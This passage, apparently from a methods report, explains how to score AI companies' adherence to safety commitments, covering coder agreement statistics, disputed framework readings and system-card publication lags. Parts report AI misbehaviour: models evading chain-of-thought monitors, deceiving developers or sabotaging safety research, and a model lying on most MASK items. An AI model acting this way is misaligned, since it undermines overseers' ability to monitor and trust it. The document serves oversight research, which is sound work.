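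xAI's new May deadline does not count as a revision of the Seoul promise, because the original deadline had already arrived. Both missed deadlines concern the same document, so their entries should share a parent number. Otherwise xAI would do worse in the tally than Mistral, which published no framework, because xAI set a second deadline and missed it.

The score can also depend on when the coder checks. A coder would have scored xAI "broken" in June 2025 but "kept late" in September. Researchers can use the twelve-month check for promises with deadlines too, if they count from each deadline and treat any earlier "broken" as provisional.

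Coders also have to check whether a company made the promise. In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI had never joined the White House commitments, under which other companies had promised such reports. But xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, which include disclosing what a model can do, so coders can count the missing report against xAI only under the Seoul text.

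#### A scoring exercise from 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Its reviewers grade companies in six domains, including governance and risk assessment, rather than scoring whether each commitment was kept. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

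These grades measure how safe a company's practices look to the reviewers, regardless of what the company promised. DeepSeek can fail without breaking a White House or Seoul commitment, because it signed neither. The grades also cover governance, as many culture assessments do, so they are not a fully separate criterion.

One of the reviewers' findings does bear on adherence. They said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. These changes belong in the category for revised promises, and a count of only broken promises would leave them out.

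### How far two coders agree

An adherence rate depends on both the company's behaviour and the scorer's judgment. To find out how much that judgment matters, two coders score the same items separately and compare their scores.

In an invented example, two coders each sort 40 promises into "kept" and "not kept".

| | Second coder: kept | Second coder: not kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: kept | 22 | 5 | 27 |
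| First coder: not kept | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The two coders agree on 32 of the 40 commitments, a raw agreement of 80%. This makes the scoring look more reliable than it is, because both coders say "kept" most of the time and would often agree even if neither had read the evidence.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. The first coder says "kept" for 27/40 of the items and the second for 25/40. If they chose at random at those rates, both would say "kept" 42.2% of the time (27/40 × 25/40) and both would say "not kept" 12.2% of the time (13/40 × 15/40). They would therefore agree on 54.4% of items by chance. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

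kappa = (0.800 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Under a widely used rule of thumb, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". These labels are arbitrary, but a kappa of 0.56 should worry a researcher who wants to rank companies that differ by only a few points.

Wang and colleagues report that their two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), which they call substantial agreement. They don't report kappa. If each scorer awarded a 1 about 53% of the time, as in the final table, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.51. This estimate depends on how often each scorer actually awarded a 1, but it suggests that "moderate" would have been more accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording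 of the commitments. That seems right, since it is hard to say what would count as "advancing privacy".

Kappa can be low for companies with good records even when the coders nearly always agree. If two coders both say "kept" on 36 of 40 items, and each says "kept" on a different two of the other four, they agree 90% of the time. Yet kappa is slightly below zero, because coders who say "kept" that often would agree about as much by chance. A researcher should therefore publish the full table of counts along with kappa. When the coders use all seven outcomes, the table also shows which categories they confuse. Confusing "broken" with "cannot be verified" is a much larger error than confusing "kept" with "kept late", which a researcher can check against the dates.

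#### Settling the disputed items

The coders in the example disagree about eight promises. The company's adherence rate could range from 55%, if none of the eight counts as kept, to 75%, if all of them do. Dropping them would give 69%, but that would be a mistake, because coders disagree most often about vague promises, and some companies make vaguer promises than others.

How to resolve a disagreement between coders depends on its cause. If one coder found a document that the other missed, sharing it settles the question. If the rule was unclear, the researcher has to clarify it and apply the clearer rule to every company, including those already scored, because applying it only to the disputed company would unfairly help or penalise that company.

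Some disputes will survive both steps because the evidence supports two readings. A third coder can decide these without knowing which coder gave which score. This is probably better than a group discussion of the kind Wang and colleagues held, in which a senior or stubborn colleague may prevail. The researcher should also keep the original scores and calculate kappa from them. The final analysis should then be repeated with the disputed items scored the other way, since the link between culture and adherence is weak if changing eight items makes it disappear.

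It also helps to find unclear rules early. Wang and colleagues developed their criteria as disagreements arose. Two coders could instead practise on a few companies outside the study, clarify the rules, and only then score the companies in the study.

#### Keeping the coders blind

The coders should not know how the companies scored on the culture measure. Suppose two companies have identical records, each with the 22 clear successes, 10 clear failures and 8 doubtful cases from the example. The coders know that one company scored 4.6 on the culture survey and the other 3.1. If they give the first company the benefit of the doubt every time and the second never, the adherence rates come out at 75% and 55%. The survey would then appear to predict adherence only because the coders knew the scores.

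Kappa would not detect a bias that both coders share. Such a bias makes them agree more often, so the scores would look more reliable even though they were less accurate.

The simplest protection is to have different people run the survey and score the commitments, with neither group seeing the other's results until both sets are final.

Hiding the companies' names is much harder. A researcher can black out "Anthropic" in an excerpt, but anyone who follows the field will recognize a passage about Claude. Coders also bring opinions from the news, and a company's public reputation may be similar enough to its culture score to bias them anyway. Having them score one commitment at a time across all the companies should help a little, because a bad impression of a company's red-teaming is then less likely to affect how they score its next commitment. The researcher can also give a sample of items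 to someone who knows little about AI companies and check whether that person gives the well-regarded companies lower scores than the coders did.

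## Cases where developer and critics read the commitment differently

Sometimes a developer and its critics agree about what the company did but disagree about what it had promised. A coder can handle this by scoring the promise twice, once under a strict reading, which demands more of the company, and once under a lenient one. A reading counts only if words in the document support it.

Unclear commitments are probably common. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score is 18%, and the frameworks omit or under-specify many elements.

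Four disputes from 2025 and 2026 involve allegations by the Midas Project. A group that looks for violations tends to read commitments strictly, and an accused company tends to read them leniently, so the coder has to check the documents directly.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, when version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was in force. The framework's main table lists what OpenAI will require for models that reach the "High" threshold in cybersecurity. One requirement is safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These address the possibility that the model itself will deceive its developers or sabotage their research, rather than misuse by people. The list makes no exception for models with little autonomy.

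The neighbouring column describes the risks, including that a model able to get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk. OpenAI wrote that this could happen "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction. This condition appears in the description of the risk but not in the requirement, and the dispute is about whether it applies to the requirement too.

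OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It had spent months preparing safeguards against misuse. For misalignment, it had a system for monitoring the model's activity inside the company after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks", the document in which it would argue that its protections are sufficient.

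The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required misalignment safeguards, and so had broken its duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the group also argued OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

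OpenAI had already addressed this in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (the committee of OpenAI leaders that reviews launches), had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reported that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about AI safety, agreed with Calvin.

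The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. Staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying how a risk could come about in a particular deployment, and a model without autonomy doesn't pose a risk that requires it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary that was online by the day after the framework came out, leaned towards the strict reading before the dispute began. It concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

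An appendix to the framework favours the strict reading more clearly. It lists claims OpenAI could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. There would be little point in listing this claim if the requirement never applied to such models. The appendix also describes the evidence OpenAI would want, which is evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluations of this kind and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, so this argument isn't conclusive, but the defence that OpenAI did not intend the strict reading is weaker when the same document explains how to meet the requirement.

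Under either reading, a lot depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and the system card contains evidence on both sides. The model passed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it make progress on cyber tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and executing multi-stage attacks run by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI also used a different standard of proof for each capability. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure this well.

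The strict score is "broken", assuming that the internal deployment was large-scale, which OpenAI does not dispute in its explanation. The lenient score is "not yet due", because OpenAI judged that the trigger had not occurred. The strict score seems better supported, but a coder should keep both. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring for misalignment across all agentic uses of GPT-6 Astra, including training, with a security response that can interrupt risky activity. This monitoring belongs in Astra's entry and does not change the February score.

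### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the duty to evaluate again

Google's duty to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance" came into question on February 12, 2026, when the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

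The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on a new model, and that the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's evaluation.

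Both the allegation and Google's replies come from Gallagher, who writes on behalf of the Midas Project, so a coder should ask Google directly which model it was. If it was a new one, the duty to evaluate plainly applied. If it was Gemini 3 Pro, whether the duty applied depends on what "material" means and which baseline is used. A jump from 31.1% to 84.6% would be material by almost any standard, but the lower figure is for the ordinary model, and the earlier version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline for an update to Deep Think.

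The coder should also distinguish between evaluating a model and publishing the evaluation. The clause Gallagher quotes is a promise to evaluate, and Google says it did evaluate the model. Under the strict reading, the promise fell due and the outcome is "cannot be verified", because outsiders cannot see the evaluations Google says it ran. Under the lenient reading, the existing evaluations were enough and the promise was "not yet due", so neither reading makes it "broken".

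Promises to publish come from other texts, such as the 2023 White House commitments. If Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the later model card covers that version, Google may have kept a publication promise seven days late, which would be a separate entry.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% rule

xAI's August 2025 rule against deploying models that lie more than 50% of the time on MASK was one week old when the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%, according to Gallagher.

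The Midas Project counts this as a plain violation. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. She objects that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

Her objection may well be right, but it concerns what the rule should have covered, and the score depends on what the August 2025 text actually covered. Gallagher describes the rule without any exception for coding models. If there was none, nothing in the text supports xAI's reading, and the score is "broken" under both readings. If the text limited the rule, for example to general-purpose assistants, the lenient score would be "not yet due". A coder needs an archived copy to check this, because xAI has since replaced that version.

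Coders also need to check the numbers at the source. Gallagher writes that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with "an honesty rate of 49%", and calls this just below the threshold. But the threshold is for lying, so her sentence makes sense only if the model lied 49% of the time. If it was honest 49% of the time, it could have lied in as many as 51% of cases, which would exceed the threshold. A coder who copied the figure without noticing this could record a false violation or miss a real one.

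xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 before SB 53 took effect, so the entry belongs with the voluntary promises.

### Risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The commitment to assign risk tiers is looser in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* than in Forlini's summary of it. OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory", and it does not list mitigations for each tier.

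OpenAI says that when a model launches, its system card or another report will give "details of these assessments". It does not expressly promise to publish the tier.

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that none of the three system cards mentions the tiers or has a section on any of the four risks. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026, and its main complaint is the missing assessment of loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks.

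The missing tiers hardly matter for two of the risks. The description of Tier 3 for cyber offence matches the description of "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so anyone with both documents can work out that Astra belongs in Tier 3. The upper tiers for biological and chemical weapons match the older thresholds just as closely.

The Preparedness Framework has no matching scale for loss of control. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts). In its Astra system card, OpenAI reports that models of Astra's class could evade those monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol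 to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI therefore published evidence about loss of control without saying which tier it implied.

Each release needs two entries, one for the promise to use the tiers internally and one for the promise to publish details. Outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI used the tiers internally, so the first entry is "cannot be verified" under both readings. Under the lenient reading, the second is "kept", provided the card contains some evidence on each risk OpenAI assessed. Under the strict reading, it is "kept in form only", on the argument that the tier is the result of the assessment and that details without it leave out the main thing. The lenient reading is at least as good here, because OpenAI could easily have written "tier" in the promise and didn't.

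Reportedly, no regulator had found OpenAI in violation of SB 53 by December 2026. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, but the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) gives the grounds as public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. A coder should not treat the absence of a finding as an acquittal. Any later finding should go in its own column, because a court may decide what the statute requires without deciding what the company's promise meant.

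### Rules for scoring ambiguous text

The table gives the scores for all four disputes.

| Promise | Strict reading | Lenient reading | When the company explained its reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Broken | Not yet due | On release day, in the system card |
| Google: new evaluation for Deep Think | Cannot be verified | Not yet due | After release, when asked |
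| xAI: no deployment above 50% on MASK | Broken | Broken, unless the text limits the rule | Date to be established |
| OpenAI: use of risk tiers, three releases | Cannot be verified | Cannot be verified | After the allegation |
| OpenAI: published details of assessments, three releases | Kept in form only | Kept | After the allegation |

Coders should score the text in force when the model was released, or when the commitment was triggered if that came earlier. The commitment at issue for GPT-5.3-Codex concerned internal deployment, and the system card describes the model as already deployed internally, so OpenAI's explanation on release day came after the trigger. OpenAI said it would make its meaning explicit in a future version of the framework, but that revision can't change what the earlier text required.

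The date of the explanation should have its own field, because it affects how much weight the explanation deserves. If a company publishes its reading months before a release, outsiders have time to object, and nobody knows yet which reading will be convenient. An explanation published with the model is less convincing, and one published only after an accusation is the least convincing. A late explanation can still be true, because people often discover that a rule is unclear only when they first have to apply it, and High cyber capability had never come up before.

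To judge whether a reading is reasonable, the researcher can show the clause and the surrounding text to several people who don't know about the dispute and ask them what it requires. If nearly all of them give the same answer, the text is probably clear, whatever the company says. This works best before the release, because once a dispute has reached the news, it is hard to find informed readers who haven't heard of it. The 2025 commentary on OpenAI's framework happened to be written before the release.

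The final step is to calculate two adherence rates, one for each reading. In an invented example, a company kept 15 of the 20 undisputed promises that fell due. It also made four disputed promises that resemble OpenAI's, one about safeguards and three about published details. Under the strict reading, all four were due and none was kept, so the rate is 15 out of 24, or 63%. Under the lenient reading, the safeguards promise doesn't count and the other three were kept, so the rate is 18 out of 23, or 78%.

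Much of that gap comes from counting the same disagreement three times. If the three releases count as one promise, the rates are 15 out of 22 (68%) and 16 out of 21 (76%), and the gap shrinks from 16 percentage points to 8. Repeated disputes over one clause should therefore share a parent number, as other linked entries do.

The researcher should apply the strict reading to every company and then the lenient reading to every company, because choosing the more plausible reading case by case lets a coder's opinion of a company influence the scores. The researcher can then test the culture measure against both rates, and should publish both results.

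### What a habit of self-favouring readings could show

In all four disputes the company preferred the less demanding reading. This is almost inevitable, because when a company chooses the more demanding reading of an unclear rule, nobody accuses it of anything and the case never reaches a watchdog's dashboard. A list of disputes will therefore consist almost entirely of readings that favour the company, even if companies usually choose the more demanding one.

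Researchers need cases that caused no dispute to learn anything about safety culture, and the GPT-5.3-Codex system card contains one. OpenAI labelled the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The company resolved this uncertainty against itself, but it resolved another in its own favour in the same launch.

The difference may be that the misuse safeguards were ready and the misalignment safeguards were not. One pair of decisions can't establish this, but a researcher could look for the same pattern across many launches. If a company is cautious only when caution is easy, that is better evidence of how much weight it gives to safety than the number of times critics have accused it. The researcher would list the unclear clauses in each framework in advance, record how the company interpreted each one, and note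 how burdensome the more demanding reading would have been.

It also matters who chose the reading and when. A spokesperson answering a journalist after an accusation will defend the company whether its safety culture is excellent or poor, so the discussion before launch reveals more. An employee may have pointed out that the safeguard column had no exception, and a manager may have thanked her or told her to drop it. Records of such conversations may exist, because OpenAI's framework allows any employee to raise concerns about possible violations and commits the company to track and investigate them. Outsiders usually can't see these records, though evaluators with employee-level access might.

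The stakes a rule creates can also lead a company to read it in its own favour. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said it put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, according to Gallagher. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. A company with weaker rules would have faced less of this pressure and given its critics less text to dispute, so a low number of disputes may only mean that a company promised little.

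Researchers could use a culture survey to ask staff about this habit, for example whether they agree that "when a safety rule is unclear, we follow the reading that demands more of us". The researchers could then compare the answers with how the company resolves unclear clauses over the following year, including those that nobody outside the company disputes.

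## Measuring how late system cards are

Anyone can look up when a model came out and when its system card did, whereas disputes over wording can last for months. Each major release adds a new pair of dates, and releases are frequent. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released seven models in ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Publication lag is the number of days from a model's release to the publication of its system card. It distinguishes a delay of a week from a delay of six weeks, which a score of "kept late" does not. It can also be measured when a promise has no deadline.

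### Four late or missing cards from 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it a "preview" and its most capable model yet. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published a card, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Critics said that Google had breached the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and a voluntary code of conduct that followed a 2023 G7 meeting in Hiroshima. The passages Nolan and Kahn quote from the three texts require reports but don't set a deadline.

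The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives its publication date as April 16, about three weeks after the launch. Google told Kahn and Nolan (*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025) that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments, and that a more detailed report would come with the final version of the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested that the card was late and thin because Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full release. The difference matters for testing a culture measure, because releasing a half-tested model is a failure of safety and withholding finished results is a failure of openness, but both produce the same lag.

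The system card for OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, was late by a similar amount. On February 2, OpenAI announced in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that Pro subscribers could use the agent that day. It published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) 23 days later, on February 25. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had done rigorous safety testing before the Pro launch, so by its own account only the publication was late. Bankston included this case when he complained that companies were failing their White House and G7 promises.

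OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and said it would not publish a system card for it at all. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, which came out two days later, did better on many benchmarks. The text of the relevant promise, the White House one, gives OpenAI some support because it covers only models more powerful overall than any already released. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o, reporting on its launch page that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. Kahn and Nolan point out that GPT-4o had posed some risks that OpenAI judged to be below its threshold, and that without a report outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed it. Two research teams later found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, according to the encyclopedia article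 *GPT 4.1*.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, according to the table of releases in systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*. Eight days later there was no card, and xAI did not answer when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The promise at issue was the Seoul one.

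xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the words "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 42 days after the release. An earlier version may have existed, so the lag is somewhere between 8 and 42 days. The card turned out to contain something worth knowing. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 got 60% to 71% of the text questions right, while human experts get 22%, and xAI named biology as its area of highest concern. The delay also made the card less useful as a record of the launch. xAI reported results for the versions "now available" in August, and it had changed Grok's instructions in July after the model misbehaved in public, so the card doesn't show how safe the model was on the day people started using it.

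### When the clock starts and stops

Before calculating any lags, the researcher has to decide which event starts the lag, which models to include, and which event ends it. These choices can change whether a card counts as late or early.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available on June 17, 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, so the April card was 62 days early by that date. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the Deep Research card appeared on the day OpenAI extended the tool from its $200-a-month plan to its $20 plan. Its lag is therefore 23 days or zero, depending on which release starts the count. Willison also reported that GPT-4.1 was open to the public under the code name Quasar for two weeks before its launch, so by the strictest count even a card published on launch day would have been two weeks late.

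Lateness should be measured from the first day any member of the public can use the model under its own name, whether free or paid, through an app or the API (the interface for software developers), even if the company calls it a preview. People can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. Google was offering Gemini 2.5 Pro to US college students while still calling it a preview.

A system card's lateness should be measured from the model's public release, not from an earlier release to a few selected testers. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model, and opened it to the public on July 9, 2026. Counting from the first date would penalize OpenAI for a precaution. The researcher should still record the earlier date, because staged releases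 are becoming common. Google, for instance, offered Gemini 4 Carbon first to cyber defenders, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports, and later to paying subscribers.

Deciding which models count as major is harder. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include a personality update to GPT-5.2 Instant, and nobody expects a system card for that. The White House scope, on the other hand, is too narrow. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than its existing Claude Fable 5, so the promise arguably didn't cover it, but Anthropic still published a card. Leaving such models out would discard most of the observations, including cards that a company published without having to.

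A workable rule is to count every model with a new name or version number that the company presents as an improvement for general use or for coding. GPT-4.1 counts under this rule. The researcher should note OpenAI's objection but still include the model, because companies shouldn't decide for themselves which models need a card. The researcher can repeat the analysis with the narrower White House scope to see whether the result changes. Two versions of one model that share a card, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, should count once.

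To measure the delay, a researcher needs two publication dates, one for the first document and one for the first version that contains what the company promised. Google's April card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long, and Google wrote in it that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". When the Future of Life Institute later compared the cards of seven developers, the card at the same web address had 17 pages, eight of them on the most serious risks. The delay was about three weeks for the first card and probably longer for the first version with the promised content.

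An addendum's publication date should be used only to measure the lag for the update it describes. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and it published *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on October 27. The lag is 24 days if the update counts as a major release; otherwise, the update is left out of the data. In either case, the addendum's date shouldn't be used to judge whether GPT-5's original card was late.

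Companies also overwrite the original publication dates. Google's own copy of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card now reads "updated May 9, 2025", though a copy on another website still shows the April date. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's official list, shows only the latest update for each model. A researcher who relied on it would date the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card to June 27, more than two months too late. A simple script that saves the companies' card pages every day avoids this problem.

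### Averages and missing cards

In an invented example, a company has released ten models. It published five cards on release day and one each on days 7, 22, 23 and 43. The tenth card was still missing on day 60.

The mean lag for the nine published cards is 10.6 days, but this excludes the worst case, the card that has not been published. Withholding late cards also lowers the mean, which would have been 6.5 days if the company had never published the day-43 card either. Giving the missing card a lag of 60 days raises the mean to 15.5 days, but this assumes the card will be published tomorrow.

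It is better to report the share of all ten releases that had a card by a certain day:

| Day after release | Releases with a card | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 7 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| 60 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The missing card now lowers every figure, and the researcher doesn't have to guess when it will arrive. The shares of cards published by day 0 and by day 30 are probably enough for most purposes. The day 0 share is the strict standard, and the day 30 share allows for a company that needed a few more weeks. Ten releases are too few to make either share precise. Eight out of ten by day 30 is a plausible result for a company whose long-run share is anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

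Simple shares don't work when some releases are too recent. Suppose the model without a card came out only ten days ago. It can't yet count as a failure at day 30, but excluding it would discard the information that it has gone ten days without a card. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, because they don't know how much longer those patients will live. They use survival analysis, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers observed them. Here the event is the publication of a card, and a release "survives" until then.

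The calculation updates the share of releases without a card each time a card is published. After day 7, four of the ten releases have no card, or 40%. The recent release leaves the calculation on day 10, so only three are still under observation on day 22, when one of them gets its card. That leaves two-thirds of the 40%, or 26.7%. On day 23, one of the last two gets its card, which leaves 13.3%. The estimated share with a card by day 30 is therefore 86.7%, compared with 80% if the recent release is counted as a failure and 89% if it is dropped.

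The method assumes that releases observed for only a short time are otherwise like the rest. That is reasonable when the time is short only because the model is new, but it would be wrong for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI said that no card was coming. Such a release should stay in the calculation as one that never gets a card.

### Releases in 2026

The table applies these rules to eight major releases from five developers.

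| Developer | Model | Public release | System card | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 5 | Feb 5 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 19 | Feb 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | Mar 5 | Mar 5 | 0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Apr 8 | Date to be established | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Jun 9 | Jun 9 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | Aug 12 | Aug 12 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3 | Sep 3 | 0 |
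| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | October | By Oct 13 | Less than 14 |

Some of these dates are better sourced than others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra's release on the same day that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) confirms the release date on the card from xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI. The dates for GPT-5.4 come from *GPT-5.4 System Card* on AI Productivity, a minor website, and those for Fable 5 come from jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, so researchers should check them against archived copies. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lag would be seven days if the public had already been using it through Deep Think, as the Midas Project suspects. Meta has published a safety report for Muse Spark, which Samadi examines in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, but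 the lag depends on the day the report first appeared.

No row with both dates shows a delay of three to six weeks like those of 2025. The change is most striking at xAI, which published Grok 4's card up to 42 days after the model's release and Grok 4.6's on the day of release.

This doesn't show that lateness has ended, because cards published on time are easier to find than late ones, and a missing card has no publication date. A search for late cards should therefore start with the gaps. The card that OpenAI published with GPT-5.4 covers the Thinking version but not GPT-5.4 Pro. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is dated April 7, but its lag can't be calculated until someone establishes when the public first got the model. The November releases also need checking, since a company that releases several models within days has several cards to finish at once.

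California's Senate Bill 53 probably explains part of the improvement. It requires developers to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model, and every release in the table came after the law took effect in January 2026. Google had already become faster by November 2025, when it published the Gemini 3 Pro card on release day, but the law had passed by then.

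This improvement makes lag less useful for testing a culture measure. If every company publishes on the day of release, lag can't correlate with anything, however much the companies' cultures differ. Lags varied more from 2023 to 2025, but few researchers were surveying staff then. After 2025, the useful evidence is mostly what companies publish voluntarily, such as reports on minor models or test results beyond the legal minimum.

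### Whether a prompt card contains anything

A company can achieve a lag of zero by publishing an almost empty document on release day. The Future of Life Institute's comparison shows how much the contents varied in 2025. The institute checked for evaluations in four areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence, automated AI research, and scheming or other misalignment.

| Model | Pages in the card | Pages on frontier risks | Areas covered, out of four |
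|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 122 | 36 | 4 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | 2, without figures |
| Grok 3 | No card found | None | 0 |

Meta wrote that it had tested Llama 4 for weapons and cyberattack risks but gave no quantitative results, so readers can't check what it found. The Grok 4 card was weeks late but far more informative.

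For a simple content check, the coder can record whether the card gives a result for each area, and whether it gives something to compare the result with, such as a threshold or a human expert's score. Samadi sets a higher standard, under which a reader should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. This describes a good card better, but two coders would find it harder to agree on whether a card meets it.

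Researchers should assess a system card's content as well as its length. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, but reviewers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, still found fault with it in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Anthropic reported the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but under a headline the reviewers considered reassuring. They found similar weaknesses in OpenAI's and Google's cards. SpaceXAI wrote that the primary purpose of its Grok 4.5 card was to detail the model's capabilities, so a researcher should check how much of it concerns safety before counting it as a safety report.

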